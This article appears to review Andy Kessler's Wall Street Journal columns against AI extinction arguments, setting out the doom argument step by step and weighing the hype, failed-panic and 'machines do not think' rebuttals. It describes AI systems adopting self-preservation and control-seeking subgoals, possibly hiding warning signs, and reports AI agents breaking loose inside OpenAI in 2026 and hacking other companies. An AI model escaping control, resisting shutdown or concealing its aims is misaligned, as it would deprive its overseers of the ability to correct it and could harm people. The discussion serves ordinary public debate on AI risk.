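# Andy Kessler's Wall Street Journal columns against AI doom arguments

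## Kessler, his column and the warnings of 2023

Andy Kessler writes Inside View, an opinion column on technology and markets in The Wall Street Journal. Since 2023 he has used it to argue against people who warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. At first he dismissed the warnings as hype and another failed panic about a new technology. By 2026 he had turned to the legal liability of AI companies. The best-known warnings he was answering appeared within about two months of each other in the spring of 2023.

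Kessler writes about AI as a former chip designer and investor, not as a researcher in the field. According to The Wall Street Journal's author page, he designed chips at Bell Labs, then worked at PaineWebber and Morgan Stanley before becoming a founder of the hedge fund Velocity Capital. His books include *Wall Street Meat* and *Eat People*, and he won the 2019 Gerald Loeb Award for commentary, a business journalism prize. The newspaper says his column covers technology and markets "and where they intersect with culture", and he writes on a wide range of topics. In the summer of 2020, these included a new DNA test, antitrust complaints, China's appetite for financial tips and Donald Trump's standing in the polls.

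### Four warnings, March to May 2023

The sequence began with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the developers did not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute dates the letter 22 March, but it seems to have reached the public a week later, since Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023)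 reports that Bengio, one of the field's most eminent researchers and the founder of that Quebec institute, signed on 29 March.

The signatories complained that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their creators, could understand, predict or reliably control. They asked whether people should let machines flood the public with propaganda, automate away all jobs, outnumber and replace humans, or take control of civilisation. The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the signatories were not seeking a ban on all AI research or on systems already on the market. Their precedents for a pause were human cloning, changes to the human germline and gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus or other organism new or stronger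 abilities. The policies they listed for governments included "liability for AI-caused harm", which Kessler would later write about. The Future of Life Institute counts 31,810 signatures.

Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies risks from advanced AI. In an essay for TIME on 29 March, he wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that the letter was "asking for too little to solve" the problem. He expected that if anyone built an AI much smarter than people under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. He therefore proposed an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the big clusters of GPUs (the chips used to train AI), track every GPU sold, and cap the computing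 power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved.

On enforcement, Yudkowsky wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs. Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. In an addendum two days later, he denied this and said he meant that states should be ready to bomb such a data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He added that he did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

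Geoffrey Hinton's warning carried a different kind of weight because he had helped to make the technology. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025) recounts his pioneering work at the University of Toronto on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting very large numbers of internal values, and his move to Google in 2013. On 1 May 2023 The New York Times reported that he had left the company, where he was a vice president and engineering fellow. SiliconANGLE's *Deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns of AI risks* (2023) reports that he told the newspaper researchers should slow AI development until they understood the risks better. In the near term he worried about misuse and convincing fake images, and in the longer term he thought AI might eliminate jobs and even humanity. He also corrected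 the impression that he had left to attack his employer. In a tweet quoted in Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023), he wrote that he wanted to discuss the dangers without considering the effect on Google, which he thought had "acted very responsibly".

The last of the four warnings was a one-sentence statement published on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside other large-scale dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also signed, as did executives from Microsoft and Google, but none from Meta, according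 to *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs Top Academics*, a post from the day of the statement's release. The organisers kept the statement short deliberately. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they wrote that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that they hoped to open up discussion. Because the statement was so short, its signatories did not commit themselves to a probability of extinction, an account of how it would happen, or a policy.

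### The doom argument, step by step

Extinction is the extreme case of existential risk, which writers on the subject define as a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future. A doom argument holds that advanced AI is likely enough to cause human extinction that people should slow or stop its development. Yudkowsky's essay makes such an argument, though the one-sentence statement does not, and Hinton has set out much of the same reasoning in interviews. The argument has four steps, which concern ability, goals, means and the lack of a second try.

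The argument first assumes that AI researchers will succeed in building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It also assumes that progress will continue from there to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual task. The pause letter referred to "human-competitive" systems, but Yudkowsky thought the real issue was what happens after AI becomes smarter than humans. He wrote that nobody can calculate in advance where the critical thresholds lie, and that a laboratory might cross one without noticing.

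Greater ability would be welcome if an AI system reliably used it for human ends, but the next step in the argument is that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its goals into it line by line. This produces what Yudkowsky called "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers", in which no one can look up what the system will pursue. He held that developers could in principle build an AI that cares about people, but that they do not know how. He feared they would build one that was indifferent to humans and would use the matter in human bodies for something else. The danger comes from any powerful system that searches hard for ways to bring about a given outcome. The system does not need to hate humans, and Yudkowsky wrote that the danger does not depend on whether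 AI systems are or can be conscious.

Hinton explains the problem of goals a little differently. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports an interview with The Atlantic in which he imagined an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best method was to get rid of people, but a really smart one would realize that the people who set the task wanted a better world to live in and had not meant that. Hinton still worries about subgoals, the intermediate aims a system adopts because they serve the goal it already has. One is to stay in operation, since a system can't complete its task once it is switched off. Another is to take control away from people, "because that's the way to get stuff done".

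A badly directed system does little harm if it can only produce text that people are free to ignore, so the argument also requires a way for the system to cause serious harm. Laboratories already make proteins to order from DNA sequences that customers email them, and Yudkowsky thought an AI confined to the internet could use these laboratories to build artificial life forms, and then its own physical technology. Hinton has mentioned cyberattacks and lethal viruses. The argument doesn't depend on either man's example being right. Yudkowsky compared humanity's position to that of a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a program far stronger than any human player. An onlooker can be confident about who will win without being able to name the moves.

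The last step of the argument is that a first failure may allow no second try, which would turn a serious accident into an extinction. Engineers normally make a technology safe by letting it fail and correcting the design. If a superintelligence escaped control and killed everyone, Yudkowsky wrote, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. He thought that getting anything right on the first critical attempt was an extraordinary demand in science or engineering. He also thought time was short, because the field had taken more than sixty years to reach the abilities of 2023, and making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long.

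The conclusion is only as probable as all four steps together. If each step has a probability of 60 per cent, given the steps before it, the chance that all four hold is about 13 per cent (0.6⁴). At 99 per cent for each step, it is about 96 per cent. Moderate doubt about every step therefore still leaves a risk of roughly one in eight, while near-certainty about the conclusion requires near-certainty about each step. These figures are only an illustration. Yudkowsky's essay contains no such calculation, and an estimate of the total risk from AI would have to include other routes to disaster, such as people deliberately using AI to kill.

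### Yudkowsky's near-certainty and Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent

Yudkowsky was close to certain of AI doom before the spring of 2023. In April 2022, in an ostensible April Fool's joke, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", since humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) opens with this episode. In the TIME essay he described universal death as "the obvious thing that would happen". A reporter recalled in the 2025 New York Times article *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* that when they first met, Yudkowsky told him there was a 99.5 per cent chance that AI would kill him. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

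That title is a conditional, and so is most of what Yudkowsky says. He is confident about what would follow if someone built superintelligence with anything like present methods, but not about whether anyone will, and he still campaigns to prevent it. A year after the book appeared, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, wrote that they were celebrating "still being alive and fighting" and gave away a thousand copies. They also recounted how AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken loose inside OpenAI that May and were hacking other companies by July. Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left, according to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*. That estimate is Soares's own and should not be attributed to Yudkowsky.

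Hinton's figure is far lower. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he puts the probability of AI destroying humanity within the next few decades at 10 to 20 per cent. On the BBC's Newsnight in September 2026, he said that 10 per cent seemed not unreasonable and 1 per cent would be silly, but that nobody knew how to produce a sound estimate. He used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thinks it is perhaps ten or fewer, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's report of the interview, *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026).

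In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, called Hinton's figure "not grounded on science" and said that all his predictions had been wrong. Hinton replied in October in a Guardian interview, which Constantin summarised. He said he was pointing to a serious risk rather than predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus after hearing that it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing. He agrees with Yudkowsky almost word for word on the argument's last step, that "you don't get a second chance" if AI takes over.

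The two men also want different things done. Yudkowsky wants people to stop training more powerful systems. Hinton told The Atlantic that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes, and he wants governments to have independent evaluators test the models. On the day his Guardian interview appeared, he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. Hinton asks for this much even though his estimate of the risk is far below Yudkowsky's because, as his bus comparison shows, a one-in-ten risk of everyone dying is far more than people accept elsewhere. Showing that Yudkowsky is overconfident therefore doesn't answer Hinton's argument.

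## The 2023 columns: doom as hype and as another failed panic

The National Review blog post *AI* reprints long extracts from one Inside View column on whether AI can become a thinking machine. The post doesn't give the column's title or date, but it includes a photograph from July 2023 and quotes another writer looking back on that year, so the column probably appeared in late 2023 or soon afterwards. The account of Kessler's early views here is based only on that column.

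Kessler predicts that "the digirati", the prominent voices of the technology world, will soon declare that machines have passed the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a questioner can tell a machine from a person by their written answers. He expects them to announce superintelligence and sentient computers next. Kessler calls AGI their "promised land" and tells his readers, "Don't fall for it", because he does not believe that machines think. But he rejects the view that chatbots merely complete sentences, expects AI to outpace people in many areas, and writes that its true power "has yet to be fully harnessed".

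Kessler is attacking hype about AI's promise here, not its dangers. His criticism still bears on the doom argument, because if AGI is not coming, nobody has to worry about what a superintelligence would want. But in the extracts he does not mention extinction, Yudkowsky or Hinton, or list earlier panics. The reference to Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, is National Review's own. Alongside the column, the magazine also quotes a much harsher passage by Andrew Orlowski, who wrote in Spiked that speculation about killer AI is "a bit like QAnon for posh people", after the American conspiracy theory. The full arguments that doom is hype, or another failed panic, come from Orlowski and other writers, some of whom also write for the Journal, rather than from Kessler.

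### The hype argument

Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, a commentary for Fortune, gives the argument in one line: everyone telling that story "is selling you something". Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

1. People who say that AI could end humanity gain money, attention or influence if others believe them.
2. People who gain from a claim often make it whether or not it is true.
3. Their warnings are therefore weak evidence of danger.
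4. So the danger is not real.

The conclusion does not follow. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of AI doom before hearing from any expert. If a company head would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning is not evidence either way, and the reader should stay at 5 per cent, not drop to zero. If another expert is six times as likely to warn when the danger is real as when it is not, that expert's warning raises the reader's odds from 1 to 19 to 6 to 19, a probability of 24 per cent. A motive to exaggerate can at most make the expert's warning as uninformative as the company head's. It does not affect reasoning that readers can check for themselves, which makes up most of Yudkowsky's TIME essay.

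How much to discount a warning about AI depends on who gives it. The heads of AI laboratories are the most obvious people to suspect of hype, since several of them signed the extinction statement. The newsletter *AI #14* joked that "the call is coming from inside the house". Such warnings could help their companies, because a product that might end the world sounds valuable and safety rules can burden small rivals more than large firms. Sam Altman's words lend this reading some support. *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (Bailey 2023), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes him writing in February 2023 about the need to "navigate massive risks". He recommended doing so by continuing to release less powerful versions and learning from the results, which was also OpenAI's business. On the other hand, a company that says its product might kill everyone risks regulation and lawsuits.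 An outsider can't tell from the statement alone which consideration weighed more.

The charge that doom warnings advertise AI products is a poor fit for Yudkowsky, who wants to shut down the industry that makes them. In *AI Doomsayer*, a Journal column whose subheading calls some critics' alarmism excessive, Galston (2025) notes that Yudkowsky has been interested in AI for decades. Galston dates MIRI's focus to 2005, long before companies were selling AI chatbots. Yudkowsky does have other things to gain, including readers, donors and standing among his followers. Galston repeats a reporter's account of weekly meetings to discuss Yudkowsky's essays, "almost like a Bible study". That may be a reason to doubt how freely the group's members would change their minds, but it isn't evidence about what a superintelligence would do.

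Hinton gave up his post at Google. Two days after the news broke, he told a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that "smart things can outsmart us", according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2023). At 75 he had less to lose than a researcher in mid-career, and the warnings made him more famous. Still, he could have kept his post and said nothing, so there is less reason to discount his testimony than an executive's. The same is true of the employees who resigned from AI companies in 2026.

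The people who warn about AI have less in common than Messer's "everyone" implies. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) divides the wider debate into factions, some worried about far-future dangers, some about chatbots and fake videos already in use, and others motivated by revenue or national security. Big Technology's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* accepts that the believers may have reached their conclusions in good faith but argues that people with other aims are exploiting them, which could be true even if the believers are right.

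A signature can also be weak evidence when the signer has no profit motive. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, signed the extinction statement but had second thoughts within days, writing in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (Schneier 2023) that he should "learn not to sign on to group statements". He did worry about catastrophic risk from AI and robotics, because such systems act directly on the physical world and are open to "class breaks", flaws that let an attacker defeat every system of a given type at once. But he expected to see new security risks coming long before they arrived, so his signature was not an endorsement of Yudkowsky's scenario.

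Another Journal columnist offered a version of the hype argument that does not accuse anyone of lying. To Vima's *Don't Let AI Fears Ruin Christmas*, a reprint of the column in a Greek newspaper, says that an AI expert who doesn't stress existential risk is "condemned to invisibility", for the same reason that Hollywood makes no films about planes that land safely. The columnist gives the example of Yann LeCun, then Meta's leading AI scientist, whom the public "barely" heard from. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* similarly complains that TIME and The New York Times gave prominence to the most alarming essays of 2023. If editors choose experts because they are alarmed, readers will overestimate how many experts are. This is a good reason not to judge expert opinion by the headlines, but it doesn't address the experts' reasons for alarm.

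The same discount applies to people who dismiss the danger. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, published an essay calling the development and spread of AI a moral obligation, "far from a risk that we should fear". May, in *Why Smart People Make Weak Arguments*, agrees that people should discount hype from those who benefit from it, but he points out that incentives also lead some writers and artists to accept weak arguments against a technology that threatens their livelihoods. After allowing for interests on every side, a reader still has to judge the arguments on their merits.

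### The record of failed prophecies

The argument from failed panics uses history instead of motive. A technology panic is widespread alarm about a new technology that later proves unfounded or exaggerated, and the argument is that AI doom is probably the latest one. Bailey, Reason's science correspondent, made the case in the summer of 2023 with four predictions:

| Who and when | What he predicted |
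|---|---|
| Bertrand Russell, philosopher, 1963 | Odds of about three to one against humanity surviving the century, because of nuclear war |
| Paul Ehrlich, biologist, 1968 | Hundreds of millions of deaths from famine in the 1970s |
| S. Dillon Ripley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, 1970 | Extinction of 75 per cent of living animal species before 2000 |
| Colin Campbell, petroleum geologist, 2002 | A peak in oil production around 2022, then war, starvation and possibly human extinction |

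Bailey concluded that people should take fears about AI "with a grain of salt". He objected in particular to the pause letter's demand that developers be confident of good effects before building powerful systems, since that would require foresight that people do not have.

Other writers have used the same argument before and since. In the week of the TIME essay, Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century’s Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) set Yudkowsky's words beside Ehrlich's "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come". Miron's *Will AI Destroy the World?* cites a 1946 warning from Einstein's committee of atomic scientists that nuclear weapons would "surely destroy our civilization". In September 2026, Thomas's *Will AI cause Doomsday?* (2026) still compared AI insiders to Chicken Little. The Journal columnist Barton Swaim has drawn a parallel with climate change, but he was writing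 about the prediction of mass unemployment, according to Cafe Hayek's *Unfortunately, AI Won’t Cause Massive “Unemployment* (2026). Cafe Hayek traces that fear back to the British hand-weavers who opposed power looms two centuries ago. The failure of those older predictions is weak evidence about whether AI will cause extinction.

The Journal's columnists did not all agree. In 2023 Peggy Noonan thought a six-month pause was too short. She complained in *A Six-Month AI Pause?* that the industry was almost entirely unregulated and that the technology's complexity "defeats control". She later reversed one of the sceptics' favourite comparisons in the title of *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It’s Real*. Y2K was the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because many stored only the last two digits of the year.

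Bailey's list does support distrust of confident prophecy. Each man was eminent, had a reputation to protect, and predicted a disaster that did not happen on anything like the scale he feared. Ehrlich's case is especially damaging, because plant breeders were already spreading the high-yielding grains that would prove him wrong when his book came out. He had extended existing trends without accounting for how people would respond to them. Anyone who is 99.5 per cent sure of an unprecedented catastrophe should find this record sobering.

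It is less of a problem for someone at 10 or 20 per cent. Even Russell's failed forecast proves less than it seems to, because his odds of three to one against survival still left a one in four chance of surviving. If a contemporary had put the risk at 5 per cent, humanity's survival to 2000 would favour that estimate over Russell's by 95 to 25, or 3.8 to 1. This is evidence that Russell was too gloomy, but a single outcome cannot show that the danger was negligible. Yudkowsky's main prediction is about what happens if someone builds superhuman AI, so nobody can score it until someone does. Critics can fairly complain that this protects him from refutation, but they cannot count an untested prediction as a failed one.

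### Which past cases to count

A forecaster who reasons from history must choose a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the likelihood of an outcome in a new one. "Technology panics" is a bad choice because a scare counts as a panic only if it turned out to be unfounded or exaggerated, so every case in the class is a false alarm by definition. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) defines a "technopanic" more loosely, as an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology. This avoids the circularity, but calling something a technopanic then means only that people reacted strongly, and they may have had good reason.

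A fairer class would be serious warnings about new technologies, including those that proved correct. Public health experts warned in the 1920s that lead in petrol would poison people, and it did so for decades. In 1974 two chemists warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, and they were right. Neither danger threatened extinction, so these cases don't make AI doom likely, but they show that a list made up only of false alarms leaves out the warnings that came true.

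Ferguson, in *The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them*, would narrow the reference class further. He says the obvious comparison for AI is with nuclear weapons and biological warfare, whose potential for catastrophe people understood very early. Sceptics can answer that a bomb, unlike a chatbot, is designed to destroy. Whether that difference matters depends on whether the doom argument is right, since its defenders say that a sufficiently able system with the wrong goals would be dangerous whatever its makers designed it for. The choice of reference class therefore depends on the dispute it was supposed to settle. Campanella (2024), in *Which AI Risks Matter*, holds that overconfident predictions are as old as AI research, but that there is still good reason to take the risks seriously.

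Some disasters may have failed to arrive because people acted on the warnings. Amar Bhidé is sceptical of alarm about AI and stresses how well societies adapt to new technology, but he writes that statecraft and deterrence "helped avert doomsday" once thermonuclear war became a real threat. If he is right, Russell's warning was partly a success. Y2K is harder to classify, because programmers spent years repairing old code and we can't know what would have happened if they hadn't. Haldar, in *AI doomers will doom us*, recalls the biologists who feared that splicing DNA might create a deadly virus or bacterium and who agreed limits on their own research. He takes this as evidence that scientists can manage risks without governments, let alone airstrikes. But the biologists also took a warning seriously before anyone had died.

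Bailey would rather have developers learn by trial and error than pause. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who asked why anyone should design controls for future AI systems before knowing how they fail. Schneier was confident that he would see trouble coming, and drew on the roboticist Rodney Brooks's remark that merely annoying and belligerent machines will appear long before murderous ones. This argument replies directly to Yudkowsky's claim that there may be no second try, and it is a better reply than the list of failed prophecies because it gives a reason why AI should resemble earlier technologies. The AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in 2026 fit Brooks's sequence fairly well, since they did harm, people noticed, and nobody died. Yudkowsky would say that such warnings help only if developers stop in response, and that a system clever enough to be lethal might hide the signs.

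It is also hard to estimate the chance of extinction from the past, because nobody survives an extinction to record it. Historians will find no human extinctions however dangerous the past was. Suppose that each of 100 technologies had carried a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone. Humanity would have had about a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all (0.99¹⁰⁰), and the survivors would find the same record as people who had never been in danger. Sceptics have a good answer. If technologies often came close to ending humanity, there should be many cases in which one accidentally killed a tenth or a third of all people, and survivors would have recorded them, but there are none. This answer is weaker for an all-or-nothing danger, which is how Yudkowsky describes superintelligence.

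### A worked example: Laplace's rule

Even a perfectly clean record does not bring the estimated risk down to zero. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a formula, the rule of succession, for estimating the chance of an event from a run of past cases. It treats the event as having some fixed but unknown probability *p* in each case, and it assumes at the start that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *n* cases in which the event never happened, the estimated chance that it happens next time is

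∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1 ÷ (*n* + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. If 100 past technologies caused no extinction, the estimate for the next one is 1 in 102, or just under 1 per cent. With about eight billion people alive, that is equivalent to an expected loss of roughly 80 million lives. It is also close to the 1 per cent that Hinton has called silly, and he meant that it was too low.

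The figure is only illustrative, because it depends on which inventions one counts. Counting 10,000 inventions gives 1 in 10,002. Following Ferguson and counting only two cases, nuclear weapons and biological warfare, gives 1 in 4. The formula gives no basis for choosing between these counts. It also treats a superintelligence and a bicycle as interchangeable cases, which neither side in the debate believes they are.

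A sceptic can also reject the starting assumption. With no past cases, the rule puts the chance that a new technology will exterminate humanity at 1 in 2, which is absurd for something like a bicycle. Suppose the sceptic starts instead from a risk of 1 in 1,000 and gives it the weight of 1,000 earlier cases. After another 100 harmless technologies, the estimate falls to 1 in 1,100. The sceptic can add that Laplace's 1 in 102 would apply equally to every new invention, and that a society that halted them all for that reason would have gone without vaccines and modern farming, and many more people would have died. A defender of the doom argument can accept all of this for ordinary inventions but reply that the 1 in 1,000 was based on inventions that do not pursue their own goals.

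## The argument that machines do not think

The idea that AI differs from earlier inventions because it may pursue its own goals seems to assume that machines can think. Kessler denies that they can in the column that National Review excerpted under the heading "AI: A Thinking Machine, Not So Much". The magazine's post dates from 28 December 2023 or later, because it also quotes Orlowski's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?* (2023), which Spiked published that day.

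Kessler starts with the Turing test, which he thinks measures only how well a machine imitates people. He grants that computers have beaten champions at chess, Go and "Jeopardy!", but he calls these "finite systems", in which computing power wins because the rules are fixed. Life has no such rules, he writes, and people face almost infinite choices. He therefore warns readers not to expect AGI, though he expects AI to outpace people in many areas. He also appeals to the "inner voice and self-awareness" that readers can observe in themselves.

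### What Turing proposed

Turing described his test, which he called the "imitation game", in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Kessler writes that Turing expected machines to imitate humans "70% of the time" after five minutes by the year 2000, but he reverses the figure. Turing predicted that an average questioner would have at most a 70 per cent chance of telling the machine from the person, so the machine would succeed at least 30 per cent of the time.

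Kessler also misreads Turing's view of thinking machines. He says Turing "brushed off his own analysis" by calling the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss. Turing was dismissing the question but keeping the test he had devised to replace it. The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* quotes Turing's next sentence, which predicts that by 2000 people would "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". Kessler concludes, "But thinking? Nah. I'm with Turing", although Turing expected educated opinion to go the other way.

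Turing's 1950 paper contains replies to both of Kessler's main objections. Turing answered the objection that a machine has no inner experience by saying that nobody can observe another person's experience either, and that people politely assume that everyone thinks. He also considered the argument that people cannot be machines because no set of rules covers everything they should do. He distinguished rules of conduct, such as stopping at a red light, from laws of behaviour, which are the laws of nature that govern a human body. People may lack a complete set of rules of conduct and still obey laws of behaviour, and a machine might do the same. The lack of a complete set of rules for life therefore does not show that no machine could cope with it.

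### The 35,000 decisions

Kessler tries to quantify the difference between games and life. He cites a University of Leicester researcher's estimate that people make more than 35,000 conscious decisions a day. He writes that to emulate humans, a computer would have to compute more than 10 to the power of 100,000 moves, "roughly 35,000 factorial".

The estimate is hard to believe, since it amounts to a conscious decision every 1.6 seconds of a 16-hour waking day. But the calculation fails even if the estimate is right. The factorial of 35,000 is 35,000 × 34,999 × 34,998 and so on down to 1, which comes to about 10 to the power of 143,845. It is the number of orders in which 35,000 decisions can be arranged. Three decisions have six possible orders, but someone who decides to get up, make coffee and put on a coat doesn't work through all six first. No human brain could get through a day if it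 had to examine every possible day first.

Language models already choose from a larger set of possibilities than the one Kessler describes. They write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a text of 35,000 tokens is one of 10 to the power of 175,000 possible sequences. The model doesn't have to list these sequences, because at each step it only scores every token in its vocabulary and picks one. The whole text takes 35,000 steps and 3.5 billion scores, which is a lot of arithmetic but routine for ordinary data centres.

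Kessler's own examples also narrowed their search. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined an enormous number of positions, but it also relied on what Gelman (2018), in *Melanie Miller says as someone who has worked in A.I. for decades*, calls "very clever heuristics to prune search". Go has vastly more possible positions than chess, but AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that won at Go in 2016, considered thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue because it had learned which moves were worth considering. Living a human day is much harder than writing a long text, but not because of the number of possible days.

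### Learning without a scoreboard

A better version of Kessler's argument about games is that they give a program clearer feedback than the real world does. The people who built the game-playing programs accepted much of this. Slashdot's *Artificial General Intelligence is Nowhere Close To Being a Reality* quotes Demis Hassabis of DeepMind as saying in 2018 that board games were "quite easy in some ways", because a program can learn exactly how each move changes the position. He said the real world was much trickier. Mind Matters (2020), a site sceptical of claims about machine intelligence, makes the same point when it says that in such games "the map is the territory". Nothing matters in a game of checkers except the board, the pieces and the rules. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of the Go program, could therefore practise against itself as often as its makers liked and learn from every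 win and loss, which nobody can do with a marriage or a war. It went on to beat its predecessor by 100 games to none.

Kessler later returned to this subject in "AI Can't Teach AI New Tricks", a column he wrote soon after OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in 2024. MishTalk's *Is AI Smarter than a 1-Year-Old?* quotes the column. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, is a counterexample to the column's title, but only for domains where results can be scored exactly.

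"Jeopardy!" fits his list of finite systems less well because, although the quiz has fixed rules, its clues can be about anything and often depend on puns. In 2018, Gelman's page described Watson, the IBM system that won it, as the closest thing so far to real AI.

The computer scientist Peter Denning makes a more ambitious argument in his book *Turing's Mistake*. According to TechNews' *圖靈假設一開始就錯了？* (2026), he holds that AI will never master tacit knowledge, the know-how that people have but cannot put into words. Sandle (2026), in *Has AI been chasing the wrong dream since Alan Turing?*, describes his central question as which parts of human intelligence people should not mistake for computation. Tacit knowledge would be out of reach if a programmer had to write down every rule, but a neural network learns from examples and can pick up patterns that nobody has stated. Kessler half concedes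 this when he credits AI's abilities to "the human logic embedded between words and sentences". Denning's argument is stronger for skills that leave little trace in text or images, such as calming a frightened patient. Even then, it would count against the doom argument only if a machine needed those skills to cause a catastrophe.

### Thinking and competence

Kessler asks for "solid definitions of thinking, intelligence and sentience", and his argument is weaker without them. He seems to treat thinking as conscious experience when he appeals to an inner voice, but as working out what to do when he gives examples from games. A machine might be able to work out what to do without experiencing anything. In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, the computer scientist Aaronson calls the question of whether AI will threaten human existence "logically distinct" from the question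 of whether it will ever "truly think". One can therefore believe that AI will threaten human existence without believing that it will ever think.

Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess without anything like human thought. Few people believe that it had an inner voice, and it did not choose its moves as a grandmaster does, but it met each of Kasparov's moves with one that improved its chances of winning. The doom argument is about the same kind of competence in a much wider field, where a system finds actions that bring about an outcome even when people try to prevent it. That is why Yudkowsky could set consciousness aside. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) presents the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's case that AI does not "think" or "reason" like humans. Even if she is right, AI could still outdo people.

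Kessler could reply that a machine without feelings wants nothing, and so would not resist being switched off. Hinton's account of subgoals is meant to answer this. In his account, a system keeps itself running because it can't finish its task otherwise, which requires it to plan around obstacles but not to fear death. People who accept the doom argument still have to show that training produces systems that pursue outcomes this persistently, and a chess program's fixed goal doesn't show that.

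Kessler could instead argue that consciousness is necessary for open-ended planning. That would connect his two meanings of thinking, but he would need evidence, and the extracts contain none. Researchers disagree widely even on whether present systems are conscious. Closer to Truth's *If a Computer Could Speak, We Could Not Understand It* repeats an AI company employee's report that three people who had thought hard about the question gave probabilities of 0.15, 1.5 and 15 per cent.

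### How fluent text misleads people

The best argument for Kessler's side is that people are poor judges of machines that talk. The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine* points out that people give personalities to cars, ships and hurricanes, and are even more tempted to do so with computers because their output is often in words. Readers associate words with thought, so they assume the computer's words came from thought too. The essay compares this to concluding that a CD player must contain an orchestra.

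Speakers at a Royal Society meeting for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper had similar doubts about his test. Communications of the ACM reports the view that Turing "overestimated the intelligence of human beings". Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing, warned at the meeting of the "powerful delusional thinking" that even a simple program can induce in normal people. The phrase comes from Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s and found that people confided in it, although it mostly turned their statements into questions.

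Fluent text can mislead people about a machine's goals as well as its understanding. Weil's *You Are Not a Parrot* (2023), a profile of the linguist Emily Bender, includes among its examples the "creepy love letters" that Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote. Bender helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a system that strings words together by probability without understanding them. Kessler thinks the label understates what AI can do, but it is a useful reminder that what a chatbot says it wants is weak evidence of what it would do. A chatbot that writes that it wants to be free has learned from many human stories in which machines want to be free.

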